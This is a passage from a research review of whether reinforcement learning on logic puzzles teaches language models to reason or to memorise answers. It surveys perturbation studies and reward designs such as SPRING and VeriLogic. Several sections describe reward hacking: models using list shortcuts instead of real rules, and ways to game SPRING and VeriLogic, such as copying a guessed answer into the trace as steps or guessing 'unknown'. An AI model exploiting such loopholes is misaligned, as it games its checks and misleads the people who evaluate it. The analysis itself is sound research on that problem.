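The average floor falls from 0.12 to 0.08 only because the trained model makes fewer mistakes, so a fall of that size in the measured score wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had removed any memories. But if the fine-tuned model's accuracy on altered puzzles rose as little as its test accuracy, random slips would explain only a small part of the rapid rise in its score.

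Models plausibly also memorise less under reinforcement learning because an outcome reward only indicates whether an attempt was right, while a fine-tuning example contains the whole answer. A model can't learn an answer from an outcome reward until it has produced that answer, a limit that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues demonstrated in their text games.

*Logic-RL* trained a model for 3,600 steps on just under 5,000 puzzles, with eight puzzles per step, so each puzzle came up about six times. The model made eight attempts each time, or about 48 per puzzle. In 48 attempts, a model that only guessed would almost certainly solve a three-person puzzle at least once, but would have only about a 31% chance of solving a seven-person puzzle. By this rough estimate, memorising answers through rewards alone is much easier on small puzzles, or in runs that repeat each puzzle many more times.

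### How far the comparison goes

The experiment used one model, one family of puzzles and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Only one of the two perturbations changes the answer. The other only reorders the statements, so a model that has memorised the puzzle can pass that test by recalling the answer. The comparison didn't include changed role names or swapped roles, which caused the worst failures in the earlier study.

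The choice of data may also have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The original model rarely solved six- or seven-person puzzles, so it could supply few training examples for them. Some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, and choosing the shortest responses would tend to favour traces with little reasoning. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, kept producing new traces as the model improved. The result may therefore be due as much to the data as to the training methods.

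Tian Xie et al. describe their result as consistent with an earlier study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). That study changed the rules of a task instead of individual puzzles. In its card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

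The table shows accuracy under the new rules. Both methods started from the same model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, after some initial fine-tuning. The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
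| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning did better in all four cases, but its gains on the card game were only 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The gap between the two methods was much larger because the fine-tuned model did so badly. Its score on the text version of the navigation task fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, which suggests that it had stopped following the new instructions, since it is unlikely to have lost all ability to navigate.

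### A test for old rules

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but in one test the prompt told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead.

The researchers also built what they call a fake environment, where the prompt calls for numbers but the checker accepts only the old words. A model can therefore succeed only by ignoring the instructions. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The harder puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

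| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Harder puzzles | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Full traces | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Full traces, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

The model trained on answers alone solved no Sokoban puzzles when it had to use numbers as commands. It could still play the game but kept using the old commands, and it solved 93% of the puzzles in a fake environment that accepted them. The commands had always been the same in training, so the model could solve the puzzles without using the part of the prompt that listed them. Using random words as commands during training fixed the problem without any reinforcement learning.

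This result also affects how to interpret tests that swap the roles of knights and knaves. In the training puzzles, knights always told the truth, so a fine-tuned model may never have needed to use the definition. In a similar fake test, the prompt could state that knaves tell the truth, while the checker accepted only the answer that follows if knights do. A model that passed would be solving puzzles under the old rule, so its failure on the ordinary swapped version would be poor evidence that it had memorised answers.

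Varied commands didn't help with harder puzzles, but training on full traces did. Combining the two gave the best results and beat reinforcement learning on the card game in nearly every test. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with five cards instead of four, where reinforcement learning reached 37% and fine-tuning 23%.

These results refute the general claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorise. They don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the full traces used for fine-tuning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues kept only the traces with right answers.

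### Larger puzzles don't test the reasoning

Many studies of RLVR test models on puzzles of a size they weren't trained on to show that they have learned to reason. A model trained on puzzles with three to seven people can't have memorised a whole eight-person puzzle and its answer. Adding more people easily makes the test harder. Chulin Xie et al. report that OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles and 67% of 18-person puzzles, where a random guess has a 1 in 262,144 chance of being right.

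Such scores can depend heavily on the test setup. Tian Xie et al. recorded 20% for a December 2024 version of o1 on eight-person puzzles. Differences in model version, prompt or method of reading answers may explain the 66-point gap, which is much larger than many of the effects researchers want to measure.

Even a reliable result on larger puzzles doesn't show that the traces are valid. Chen and colleagues repeated the *Logic-RL* design, training one model with an outcome reward and another with the reward from their own method, which has the model list the reasons for each step. Both models trained on puzzles with three to seven people and were about equally accurate on puzzles with two to eight. But a GPT model that judged the traces rated the second model's reasoning as sounder at every puzzle size, particularly on the eight-person puzzles.

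A language model rated the traces for soundness, and it may accept or reject them for the wrong reasons. Still, both models passed the size test about equally well, so the test couldn't detect the difference in their reasoning. The size test can show that a method works on new puzzles, but not whether the method is deduction, a shortcut or hidden computation.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proposes a more informative design. It uses synthetic tasks that can be solved with several identifiable strategies, then changes the tasks in a controlled way between training and testing. This shows which strategy RLVR favours and whether that strategy still works after the change. For knights and knaves, researchers could record whether a model tries cases or starts from a self-contradictory statement, then test it on puzzles that have no such statement.

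### Traces of the training puzzles after RLVR

Another way to look for memory is to test whether a trained model responds to its training puzzles differently from new ones. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on some knights and knaves puzzles and satisfiability problems but not others, then tried to identify the ones used in training.

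Their method has three steps:

1. The model solves the puzzle, and the researchers record how uncertain it is about each next token.
2. They show the model its own response and tell it to solve the puzzle in a different way, again recording its uncertainty.
3. They compare the two patterns. If they are very similar, the model has probably kept to the same path, which the researchers take as a sign that the puzzle was in its training data.

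On knights and knaves, the method reached an AUC of 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.63 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. On satisfiability problems, it reached 0.67 for both models. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the AUC on knights and knaves was about 0.6 with each of three training algorithms, including GRPO. Older methods, which look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, were mostly close to chance on knights and knaves.

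Reinforcement learning therefore seems to leave a faint trace of the training puzzles in the models. The weak signal could mean that the models memorized little or that the method is bad at detecting what they memorized. The training and comparison puzzles may also have differed in ways unrelated to memory, because the researchers took the former from existing datasets and generated the latter. Such differences could explain why one older method had an AUC of 0.31 on the satisfiability problems, which is as far below chance as 0.69 is above it.

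Even a strong signal wouldn't show that the model recalled the answers. A model rewarded for one derivation of a puzzle may repeat it when told to find another, and that derivation could be valid. Changing a statement in the same puzzles would test whether the model adapts its derivation to the changed clues.

### Longer training can bring new shortcuts

In the train puzzles described earlier, Helff and colleagues' main test was to rename all the trains. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the eastbound trains fails because it contains the old names. Rewording a knights and knaves puzzle doesn't expose a remembered answer in this way, because the answer stays correct.

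Models trained with RLVR differed widely on this test. GPT-5 used such a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-nano used one on 368. Half of GPT-5-nano's shortcuts were on the hardest quarter of the tasks, where it found a real rule only 3% of the time.

The amount of training may matter too. OLMo-3 32B, an open model, never used a shortcut, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, used 13. That number is small, and the two models may differ in other ways, but the shortcut also appeared late in the team's own experiment with a checker that accepted lists. For about the first 250 steps, the model earned nearly the same reward whether or not the checker renamed the trains, so a perturbation test early in that run would have found almost nothing. The two rewards then diverged, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10.

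## Changing famous puzzles to expose recalled solutions

Altering a puzzle can also expose solutions that a model memorized before reinforcement learning. Many websites print famous puzzles with their solutions, so a model trained to predict web text has probably seen both. It may therefore recall an explanation along with the answer and write that explanation out as its trace.

The original version of a famous puzzle is a poor test of deduction because a model can recite a known explanation. That explanation is usually a valid derivation, so it would pass a solver's check of every step. The model may also need the recited steps to reach the answer, in which case cutting the trace short would change the answer too. If someone changes the puzzle, the same explanation may still be coherent, but it no longer follows from the clues.

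One cost of the method is that researchers have to edit famous puzzles largely by hand, so the test sets are small.

### Puzzles edited until they are trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

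The chameleons can't all become the same colour. At the start, the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and no meeting changes that remainder. If all 45 chameleons had the same colour, the remainder would be 0.

The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer, "yes", which would have earned full marks under an outcome reward, but it reused the old proof. It calculated that the remainder was 0 at the start and would also be 0 if all were maroon, and concluded that they could all turn maroon. That doesn't follow, because an unchanging remainder can only rule outcomes out. Three purple chameleons alone on an island also have a remainder of 0, but they can never turn maroon because they have no other colour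 to meet.

Human annotators checked the models' solutions for errors and unnecessary steps carried over from the original puzzles. They found at least one in 6 of o1's 58 right answers, 4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61 and 13 of GPT-4o's 19. Some of these solutions may still have been valid, because an unnecessary step was enough for a solution to be counted.

Material recalled from the original puzzles led to wrong answers more often. In the famous Linda problem, people judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is at least as likely, because it includes the second. The edited version states that Linda is active in the movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 explained the fallacy from the original problem and chose "bank teller". On 22 of the 97 edited puzzles,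 it gave nearly the complete original solution and a wrong answer.

Malek and colleagues tested whether models failed the trivial puzzles because they were recalling known solutions or because they couldn't do the reasoning. They moved 64 of the puzzles to new settings and kept the logic the same. For example, they replaced the chameleons in one puzzle with football fans who switch teams.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new setting |
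|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model tested did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points, so the familiar wording probably misled them. But the way the researchers chose the puzzles exaggerates the difference. They told editors to try again if large models solved an edited puzzle, which lowers the scores in the middle column. They also had models write the new settings and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it, which raises the scores in the last column. Even so, o1 failed 41% of the trivial puzzles in their new settings, so recall of famous wording can't account for all its failures.

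### Classic puzzles with new answers

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) introduces 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The variants keep the general form of the reasoning but have different answers. The paper tests eleven models and reports that the best came close to perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the variants, human graders marked 59.7% of o3's answers correct, 58.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 54.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 29.5% of GPT-4o's. Five open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

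In one classic puzzle, an ant stands at each corner of a triangle, picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. There are eight combinations of directions, and the ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, every ant goes clockwise, so they cannot collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 3/4. One did so by interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction".

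After that substitution, the rest of the trace is a valid derivation for the original puzzle. A solver that used the model's own translation of the clues would find nothing wrong.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the steps in 50 traces from the five open models by whether the premise and the conclusion were right.

| Kind of step | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
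| Logically sound | Right | Right | 46–51% |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong | 25–35%, together with the next row |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong | See above |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or finding | None | 17–19% |

In about a third of the errors in conclusions, the model failed to discard all the invalid options (incomplete elimination). These shares are rough because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 71% of the time.

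### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of several models from early 2026, using 30 riddles paired with altered versions that need no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which makes sense with the ordinary meaning of the words.

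Nine models answered each question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, they looked for a trick that wasn't there.

The study also measured memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original text, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise have a 50% chance of solving each version would have about a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version.

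| Model | Riddles reproduced almost word for word | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3% | 80.1% | 53.4% |

This is better evidence that memorisation hurts performance than a drop in accuracy alone, because the researchers didn't have to infer memorisation from the failures. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles, and Gemini solved three times as many of the altered versions, so a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version.

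The models answered without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore provide little evidence about the long traces that models learn to write through RLVR.

### New words for the same logic

Researchers can also change a famous puzzle's wording without changing its logic. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) did this with two grid puzzles known as "Einstein" and "Zebra", each with five houses and five attributes. They replaced one to five of the attributes, for example drinks with hobbies, and measured the share of cells a model filled in correctly. Random placement gets 20% of the cells right.

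GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. With all five attributes replaced, they did little better than random placement. Replacing the values with others of the same type, such as "yellow" with "azure", had a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two attributes replaced, then got worse. Every version requires the same deductions, so the GPT models' success on the original probably came mostly from recall.

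Rewording a puzzle doesn't always hide its source, however. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on classic probability puzzles fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles. Some of the stronger models still recognised the originals, so they could have recalled the solutions. Several models also answered "switch", the solution to the Monty Hall problem about choosing between doors, when that answer no longer fitted the puzzle.

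### Typing errors, ambiguous variants and human slips

A reader who sees "randomly pick the clockwise direction" might reasonably suspect a typo. A model that answers the famous question instead may be trying to help, even if it could have solved the puzzle as written. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) reports traces in which models dismissed a stated condition as a typo or a translation mistake.

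Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Recitation over Reasoning* with 158 pairs of simple Chinese text problems. In one original, two cars drive towards each other and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. Scores were on average 52 points lower on the altered versions. When the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording, scores on the altered versions were still 47 points below those on the originals.

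o1 gained the most from this instruction, rising from 29.9% to 41.0% on the altered problems, while DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 22.7% to 26.3%. The instruction also had a cost. Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4% on the original problems, and Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem hadn't defined "fair".

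Jang and colleagues tried similar instructions on altered competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, depending on the wording. Suspected typos therefore seem to explain part of the loss but not most of it. This explanation is also less plausible for the altered riddles, since "rode out on Monday" doesn't look like a mistake.

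Ambiguity is a more serious problem for some variants. In a classic riddle, a condemned prisoner must choose between three deadly rooms, and the safest contains lions that must be dead because they haven't eaten in three years. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions and falsely claimed that three days without food would leave them dead or harmless. But the official answer is a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", and a reader could easily doubt that it is safe. Fascendini and colleagues have a clearer version in which one door leads to an empty room.

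The graders for *PHANTOM RECALL* accepted only answers with the same meaning as the official one, even if another answer also fitted the story. But the team revised puzzles when it noticed a second valid answer, and turned 43 open-ended variants into more restricted questions. Fascendini and colleagues scored their riddles once accepting only the official answers and once also accepting other logically valid ones. The models did much worse on the altered versions under both rules.

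In the same study, 100 adults answered six questions each. They solved 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions, whereas the models did better on the originals. However, the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the comparison is between models that had often memorized the originals and people who mostly hadn't heard them. Someone who has heard the riddle about the horse many times might also answer the altered version too quickly.

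Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with a prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and check the answer against the question. The prompt raised the accuracy of the five open models by between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points, so they could solve some of the variants they had failed. Even the best of these models reached only 56.4% with the prompt.

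### Comparing models with and without reasoning training

The models probably learned the famous solutions in pre-training. To find out whether reinforcement learning makes them more or less likely to recite those solutions, researchers need to compare a model with and without that training. No one seems to have published this comparison for outcome-reward training on logic puzzles, but several studies compare related models.

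Jang and colleagues built PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions based on ten classic puzzle ideas, and sampled 16 responses to each question. One question makes the rabbits in Fibonacci's breeding puzzle permanently infertile. In its trace, a reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
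|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Same model, thinking on | 65.9% | 65.6% |

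The largest drops in this table come from switching on long reasoning in a single model. Both modes use the model after its reasoning training, so these drops measure the effect of writing a long trace, not of the training. In the two pairs of separately trained models, accuracy rose by 8 points in one and fell by 3 in the other, though the fall is within the margin of error.

The study's main measure makes the reasoning models look worse. It counts only responses that show an understanding of the changed conditions, as judged by another language model from the opening of the trace. QwQ-32B scored 39.1% and the older Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 40.9%. But 98% of QwQ-32B's responses were judged to show that understanding, compared with only 73% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's, so the measure excludes many more of the older model's failures and overall accuracy is the fairer comparison.

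On the Chinese problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the original versions and 22.7% on the altered ones, compared with 71.9% and 18.7% for DeepSeek-V3. R1's training helped much more where the familiar solution still worked. That training included supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so neither the gains nor the remaining failures can be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

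Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking seems to have done worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on easy questions in general, including those without famous wording. It solved 36% of the 64 trivial puzzles, compared with 53% for the ordinary model. The gap was larger in the new settings, at 48% against 70%, so the lower score on the trivial puzzles probably isn't a sign of stronger recall.

The closest test of an outcome reward uses Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with a simple reward for right answers. On 34 altered AIME problems, it scored 43.0% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 51.5%. On 50 altered MATH problems, it scored 40.5% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.0%. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the results don't show a clear effect in either direction. The two models also may not be an exact before-and-after pair. Jang and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned model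 as the starting point, but the title of the Open-Reasoner-Zero report refers to reinforcement learning on the base model, which has had no instruction training.

A large drop in accuracy after a puzzle's premises are changed doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of an RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions' premises contradicted real-world knowledge. This compares one model on two kinds of question, and a model without RL training might have fallen just as far.

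*OMEGA* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that require a different strategy from the training problems. On most of these, accuracy remained low after training, often at 0%. For problems about the rank of a matrix, training greatly improved accuracy on the familiar kind but reduced accuracy on the changed kind from 70% to 40%. Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at problems that need another method. But the model practised the familiar method during this training, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning strengthens recall of solutions from the web.

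## Changing the reward so that valid deduction pays

An outcome reward gives the same score to a recalled solution, a lucky guess and a valid derivation. Several teams have tried to change this by rewarding some feature of the reasoning trace, or by showing the model good traces before reinforcement learning begins. Their methods differ in what they inspect and how much work they add to training.

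| Remedy | What it inspects | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| SPRING, by Ali and colleagues | Formal statements in the trace | Several solver queries per statement |
| VeriLogic, by Chen and colleagues | Two proofs, three verdicts and their agreement | Lean checks on up to two proofs per response |
| Expert traces, by Yu and colleagues | Nothing during reinforcement learning | 2 to 512 traces from a stronger model |
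| SR bonus, by the same team | Whether a second model reaches the same answer from the trace alone | Two queries to that model per response |
| CIR bonus, by the same team | Whether cutting the trace short changes the answer | Ten shortened copies of each trace |
| FaithRL, by Gui and colleagues | Whether each step uses the required evidence | About 14% more GPU time, plus annotated evidence |
| *LogicPuzzleRL* | Layout, each step and the final answer | Reference steps for each puzzle |

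A method can raise accuracy without improving the traces. It can also seem to beat outcome-only training because it uses a different output format or more computing power.

### Paying for novel steps

SPRING, from September 2026, has the model write a formal version of the clues, a trace that alternates prose with formal statements, and an answer. Every response earns a base reward:

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

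The first term pays for output that a program can translate, the second for the alternating layout and the third for the right answer. If the model's formal clues have a unique solution, the response also earns a process reward:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}$$

The process reward counts in full when the final answer is right and at half weight when it is wrong. A step is novel if it follows from the clues but not from the rules and earlier steps alone. The consistency term checks whether the steps and the final answer can all be true at once.

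One of the paper's examples is a puzzle with three islanders. A says that B is a knave, B says that A and C are the same type, and C says that A is a knight. The only solution is that A and C are knaves and B is a knight. The table gives the reward for five possible responses, assuming that the novelty and contradiction terms are fractions of the steps.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete derivation, right answer | 1.55 |
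| Restated clues, then a right guess | 1.15 |
| Right guess, copied into the trace as three bare steps | 1.55 |
| Complete derivation, but the answer contradicts it | 0.45 |
| Guess with every type wrong, copied into the trace | 0.33 |

The reward scores a derivation higher than restated clues, but not higher than a correct guess copied into the trace. The clues of a single-solution puzzle entail every true statement about the islanders, so a correct guess such as "A is a knave" counts as valid and novel without any argument. This weakness follows from the definitions, but Ali and colleagues don't report a model exploiting it.

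Without the novelty term, the reward would favor restating clues even more. Suppose the reward is based on valid steps and the model gets nine out of ten real deductions right. Ten deductions then contain one error on average, while ten copied clues contain none. If the reward is the number of valid steps, the model can increase it by copying more clues. If the reward is the fraction of steps that are valid, the model scores highest by making no deductions.

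Ali and colleagues tested a related case by removing the novelty term and keeping the other two process terms. On *ZebraLogic*, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 19.3%, below the 36.0% it reached with an outcome reward in the same format. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 61.4%, and its solved traces grew from 22 steps to 35. Restating clues could explain the extra length, but the researchers didn't count restated clues. The failed traces also contained more contradictions, 6.8 per 100 steps compared with 0.5, which restating clues can't explain.

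### What SPRING improved

The table compares SPRING with outcome-only training, both using the same mixed format of prose and formal statements. Each pair gives accuracy with the outcome reward first, then with SPRING. Phi-4-Reasoning is a Microsoft model.

| Model | *ZebraLogic* | AR-LSAT | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% → 54.0% | 35.7% → 47.0% | 73.6% → 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.1% → 73.7% | 66.5% → 72.2% | 76.6% → 88.7% |
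| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% → 55.7% | 29.1% → 34.3% | 81.4% → 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% → 77.9% | 67.3% → 73.9% | 77.1% → 93.1% |

SPRING scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Its largest gains over the best outcome-only result were 15.43 points on ZebraLogic, 11.39 on AR-LSAT and 16.00 on knights and knaves. The ZebraLogic gain was with Qwen3-1.7B, whose best outcome-only result used an ordinary prose prompt. Compared with the outcome-only result that used the same format as SPRING, the gain was 18 points.

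The output format can matter more than the reward. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained with an outcome reward alone, scored 29.1% on AR-LSAT in prose and 66.5% in the mixed format. Adding the solver's feedback raised the mixed-format score by less than 6 points. If SPRING had been compared only with outcome-only training in prose, the whole 43-point difference would have looked like the solver's effect.

The mixed-format comparison is fairly good. Both methods used groups of eight attempts and up to 25 passes through the same small training sets of 250 grid puzzles, 900 AR-LSAT questions and 300 knights and knaves puzzles. Early stopping may have made some runs longer than others, and the outcome-only reward lacked the small layout term. But the researchers averaged the results over three runs, and SPRING's standard deviation was never above 1.1 points.

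The evidence about the traces is weaker, because Ali and colleagues didn't report these measurements for the outcome-only models. The nearest substitute is a version of SPRING without the novelty and contradiction terms. With that version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 66.14% on *ZebraLogic*, the same as with the outcome reward.

| Measure | Without novelty and contradiction terms | Full SPRING |
|---|---|---|
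| Steps per solved trace | 34.8 | 22.4 |
| Formal statements the solver could read, solved traces | 69% | 98% |
| Valid statements among those | 95% | 99% |
| Contradictions per 100 steps, failed traces | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The traces became shorter and much easier for the solver to read. Validity rose by only 4 points among the readable statements in solved traces, so the larger improvement was in writing proper formal statements.

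These measures also don't show whether the traces were complete. On puzzles with five houses and three attributes, the full model solved 97% but wrote only 4.1 novel steps on average. Fixing the solution one value at a time takes 12 statements, four for each attribute, because the fifth value then follows from the rules. A clue may supply some values directly, and one step can state several, but many of these traces probably left out part of the derivation.

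### When the model writes its own clues

The model translates the clues itself, so a mistranslation can make false steps look true or true steps look false. If the model turns a hard puzzle into an easier one with a unique solution and solves that instead, it can receive a reward of up to 0.60 despite a wrong answer. If the formal clues contradict each other, the reward for a wrong answer is at most 0.25.

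The stored answer limits this exploit because a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But a model that guesses could also write formal clues that lead to its guess. If the guess is right, the response would get as much or nearly as much reward as a genuine derivation.

The consistency verdict can also be wrong. In one printed failure, the answer gives houses 1 and 2 the same style and the same flower, which the rules forbid, but the solver still classed the output as consistent.

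### Proofs for and against a claim

VeriLogic (November 2026) has the model decide from given premises whether a claim is true, false or unknown. The model writes one section arguing for the claim, one arguing against it, and one explaining why the premises might not settle it. Each section ends in a yes-or-no verdict, and a yes in either of the first two requires a proof in Lean.

The reward scores each section on up to three points:

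1. The verdict matches the correct label.
2. Lean accepts the proof (only in the first two sections).
3. The verdict agrees with the final answer and, in the first two sections, with whether Lean accepted a proof.

GRPO compares each section with the same section in other responses and applies the resulting advantage only to that section's text. A separate reward for the final answer and the layout applies to the whole response. If a claim is true and the model answers "true" with an invalid proof, the section for the claim earns the first point but not the other two. An outcome reward would give that response full credit.

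VeriLogic's section rewards work better when each score applies only to its own section. On Qwen3-8B, they averaged 93.67% accuracy over six sets of logic problems, compared with 92.70% for ordinary GRPO. Applying every section's score to the whole response lowered accuracy to 90.76%, and swapping the scores for the first two sections lowered it to 72.75%.

As in SPRING, nothing checks the prose, so a bad argument next to a proof that Lean accepts still earns the full reward. Lean also can't detect formal premises that misrepresent the original text.

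"Unknown" answers are even easier to fake. When the correct label is "unknown", the claim can be neither proved nor disproved, so no response can earn the proof point. A model that guesses "unknown", rejects the other two verdicts and submits no proofs therefore earns as much as a careful response could, whatever its third section contains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two failed proofs don't establish "unknown". For a finite puzzle, the reward could require the response to include two assignments that a program confirms fit the clues, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

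VeriLogic's main results look much stronger than the section rewards alone can explain:

| Model | GRPO | Full VeriLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.70% | 96.53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.06% | 67.39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.03% | 90.44% |

The full system can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times at test time, while the GRPO models get no repairs. The fair comparison is on Qwen3-8B without repairs, where the output structure and training budget were the same. The gain there was 0.97 points, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions, and ordinary variation between training runs could produce a difference that large.

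Chen and colleagues show that accuracy improved but not whether the traces did, because they don't compare how often the two trained models' proofs pass before any repairs. When they tested the models without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 73.61% after VeriLogic training and 72.44% after GRPO. Both scores were at least 20 points lower than with written reasoning, so the models needed it for many questions.

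### Showing the model a few good traces first

Yu and colleagues left the reward unchanged in their first remedy. They took the eight tasks on which traces had contributed least, including 4×4 Sudoku and futoshiki, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the explanations with the final answers removed, then trained it with the usual outcome reward. The table shows approximate values at the end of training. CIR measures how much the answer depends on the trace, and SR measures whether the trace is enough to recover the answer.

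| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

More expert traces generally led to higher final accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without them and at roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets.

Even two examples made a difference, which suggests that the model could already write useful steps but rarely did so. With 64 or 512 examples, it may also have learned methods from o3-mini that it didn't have before. All the runs used the same output format and the same reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned models had extra training and help from a stronger model.

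The traces improved in that the answers depended on them more and a second model could recover the answers more often. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, though. An expert that explains its solutions clearly but sometimes makes mistakes could teach the model to make the same mistakes.

### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

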